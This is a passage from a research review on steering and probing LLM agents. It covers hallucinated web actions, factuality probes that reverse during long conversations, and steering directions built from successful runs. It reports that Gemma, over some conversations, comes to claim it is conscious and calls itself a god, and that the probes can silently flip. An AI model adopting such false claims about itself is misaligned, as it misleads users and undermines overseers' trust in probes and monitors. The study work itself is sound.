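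The effect also depended on the prompt's layout. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same tasks with the actions in a numbered list instead of JSON format, the same direction corrected 58.1% of errors and still spoiled 7.0% of valid actions. The percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 errors corrected in the original format and 18 of 31 in the new one. The samples are small, but a drop this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The direction apparently captures something about the format as well as whatever distinguishes valid from invented elements, so a company could lose much of the benefit with a routine change to its prompts.

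The researchers had less success finding the responsible components. Amplifying the output of a single MLP block tenfold could make the model abandon a valid element, but when they amplified the block in layer 15, for example, the model wrote a string like "VA R-1000000000" instead of a plausible wrong name. Of the dozens of combinations of heads and MLP blocks they tried, the best tripled the output of all heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of errors and spoiled 2.4% of valid actions.

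### Localizability and stationarity

Aghzal and colleagues trace these difficulties to two assumptions behind most circuit research. One, localizability, is that a small set of components and positions within one step accounts for the behaviour, and that this set stays much the same across examples. The component interventions had only a weak effect, which is evidence against this assumption as it applies to components.

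It also failed for the positions in the input. At steps where the model wrote "Search", the researchers added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. Noise in the action list reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. So the list matters, but this doesn't show which property of the list leads the model to invent an element. Even the list's importance varied across valid steps. In about half of them, the agent had already used the same element value and could copy it from its history, so corrupting the list changed little.

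This variation is an obstacle to circuit discovery, but it is also a small conditional pattern that an organization could find useful. An agent that has used an element before can name it again without reading the current list. The agent may therefore repeat an old action after the page has changed, a risk worth testing.

Stationarity is the assumption that inputs stay comparable, so a researcher can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. This is difficult with an agent, because its context grows at every step and each action leads to a different page. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by taking steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, removing that action from the list, and running the step again. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in 28% of pairs, and the word overlap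 between their pages had fallen to 0.52. Patching from one run into the other at that point would carry over many differences at once.

In the tool-call study, Gong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping the whole history fixed, intervening at one decision and looking only at the next token. This gives a clean comparison for that step but does not show what would have happened afterwards. Their results also suggest that a behaviour can be localizable in one sense and not in another. The call decision passes through a single position at layer 24, but when they searched for a circuit of components, they found that reproducing the decision accurately required computation spread over many parts of the model. Similarly, in the web study, one direction corrects most errors, but no small group of components does. So far, researchers have found it easier to influence the state that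 precedes an agent's action than to explain how the model arrived at that state.

SAE features did not close this gap in the web study. Aghzal and colleagues applied a public SAE with 131,072 features to the same model, and most of the features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions promoted unrelated words. They suspect that an SAE trained on ordinary text lacks features for goals, plans and the state of a website. They propose training SAEs on records of agents at work.

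### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction can also change its meaning while a single conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind studied directions for factuality, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", gave the model each question with both possible answers, and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. They summarized the result as a margin:

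margin = sum over questions of (probe score of the true answer − probe score of the false answer).

If the probe gives the true answer to a question a score of 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If after some conversation it gives the true answer −0.5 and the false one 1.5, the question adds −2, and the probe now ranks the false answer as more factual.

In the first test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day", and two questions with inverted answers followed. The probe's scores for new questions then reversed, as did those of a similar probe for ethics. The probe may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to find a direction that marks the truth in both.

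This more robust direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, while the margin for questions about the subject of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

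| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, an answer counts as "correct" if the model denies having experiences, a standard some philosophers would dispute. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

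The researchers ran several controls to narrow down the cause. They had replayed conversations that Gemma did not write, but a new conversation in which Gemma gave its own replies had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued with each other, the direction flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories on related subjects had much weaker effects. When the model was asked in a final exchange to review its earlier answers and it criticized them, the margin moved part of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing at the moment, not a lasting change in what it knows.

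A team that tested its factuality probe with general questions in the middle of a conversation could conclude that the probe worked, even though it had reversed on the subject under discussion. Steering can reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model answer "yes" more often when there was no preceding conversation. The same direction made the model answer "no" more often after the chakras conversation, but it worked as intended after the consciousness conversation.

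The researchers tested only a few of these conversations, mostly about extreme claims, and none involved tools. They also measured factuality after the answer was already in the text, so the experiments don't show that the reversed direction caused the model's answers. In long customer-service conversations, the tool-call vector pushed in the expected direction on average in all seven models, so a long context doesn't reverse every direction. Which directions it affects may depend on whether the conversation puts the property in question, but nobody has yet tested this for an agent at work.

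### Comparing successful and failed runs

In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from whole tasks that an agent had completed or failed, rather than from a concept such as factuality. They collected four attempts per task by GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model, and replayed the transcripts in a smaller open model. They then paired moments from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, matching the kind of tool in use where possible. For each pair, they compared how the smaller model's activity changed between receiving feedback and responding to it. They averaged the differences to get a direction, which they added to the smaller model's activity before every response when it worked by itself.

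On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, every model completed more tasks:

| Model | Unmodified | Direction from whole runs | Direction from matched moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Gains of five or six tasks could partly be luck, but all three models also improved by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points on 500 exam questions. Comparing the last two columns suggests that matching the moments helps, though the difference for Gemma is a single task. Written advice to make better use of feedback had mixed results and lowered Gemma's total from 18 to 13.

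This design follows Safety-II's advice to study success as well as failure, and it draws on many tasks and situations. But it produces one fixed direction, which Du and colleagues apply at the same strength before every response. The direction can improve performance without showing what the successful attempts had in common. They also built and tested each direction within the same benchmark, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to other work.

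### How the models compare with deployed systems

The models in all these experiments have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Companies generally don't publish the sizes of their leading commercial models, so performance is a better basis for comparison. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 54.5% of tasks on average, compared with 33.7% for the unmodified Qwen3.6-27B, the best of the three smaller models. An organization that runs an open model of this size could apply the methods directly, but customers of commercial providers usually can't because they don't have access to the model's internal activity.

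We also don't know which findings would change with model size. Better agents probably make fewer errors, which would make a correction that spoils 7% of valid actions harder to justify. But Aghzal and colleagues note that even leading models have invented page elements in earlier tests with a similarly restricted set of actions. In the conversation experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found clear reversals in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 but little change in the 4-billion-parameter version. They can't say whether this is due to size itself or to the smallest model's weaker use of context. Either way, results from small models may understate how much a direction can shift in the systems that organizations use for long tasks.
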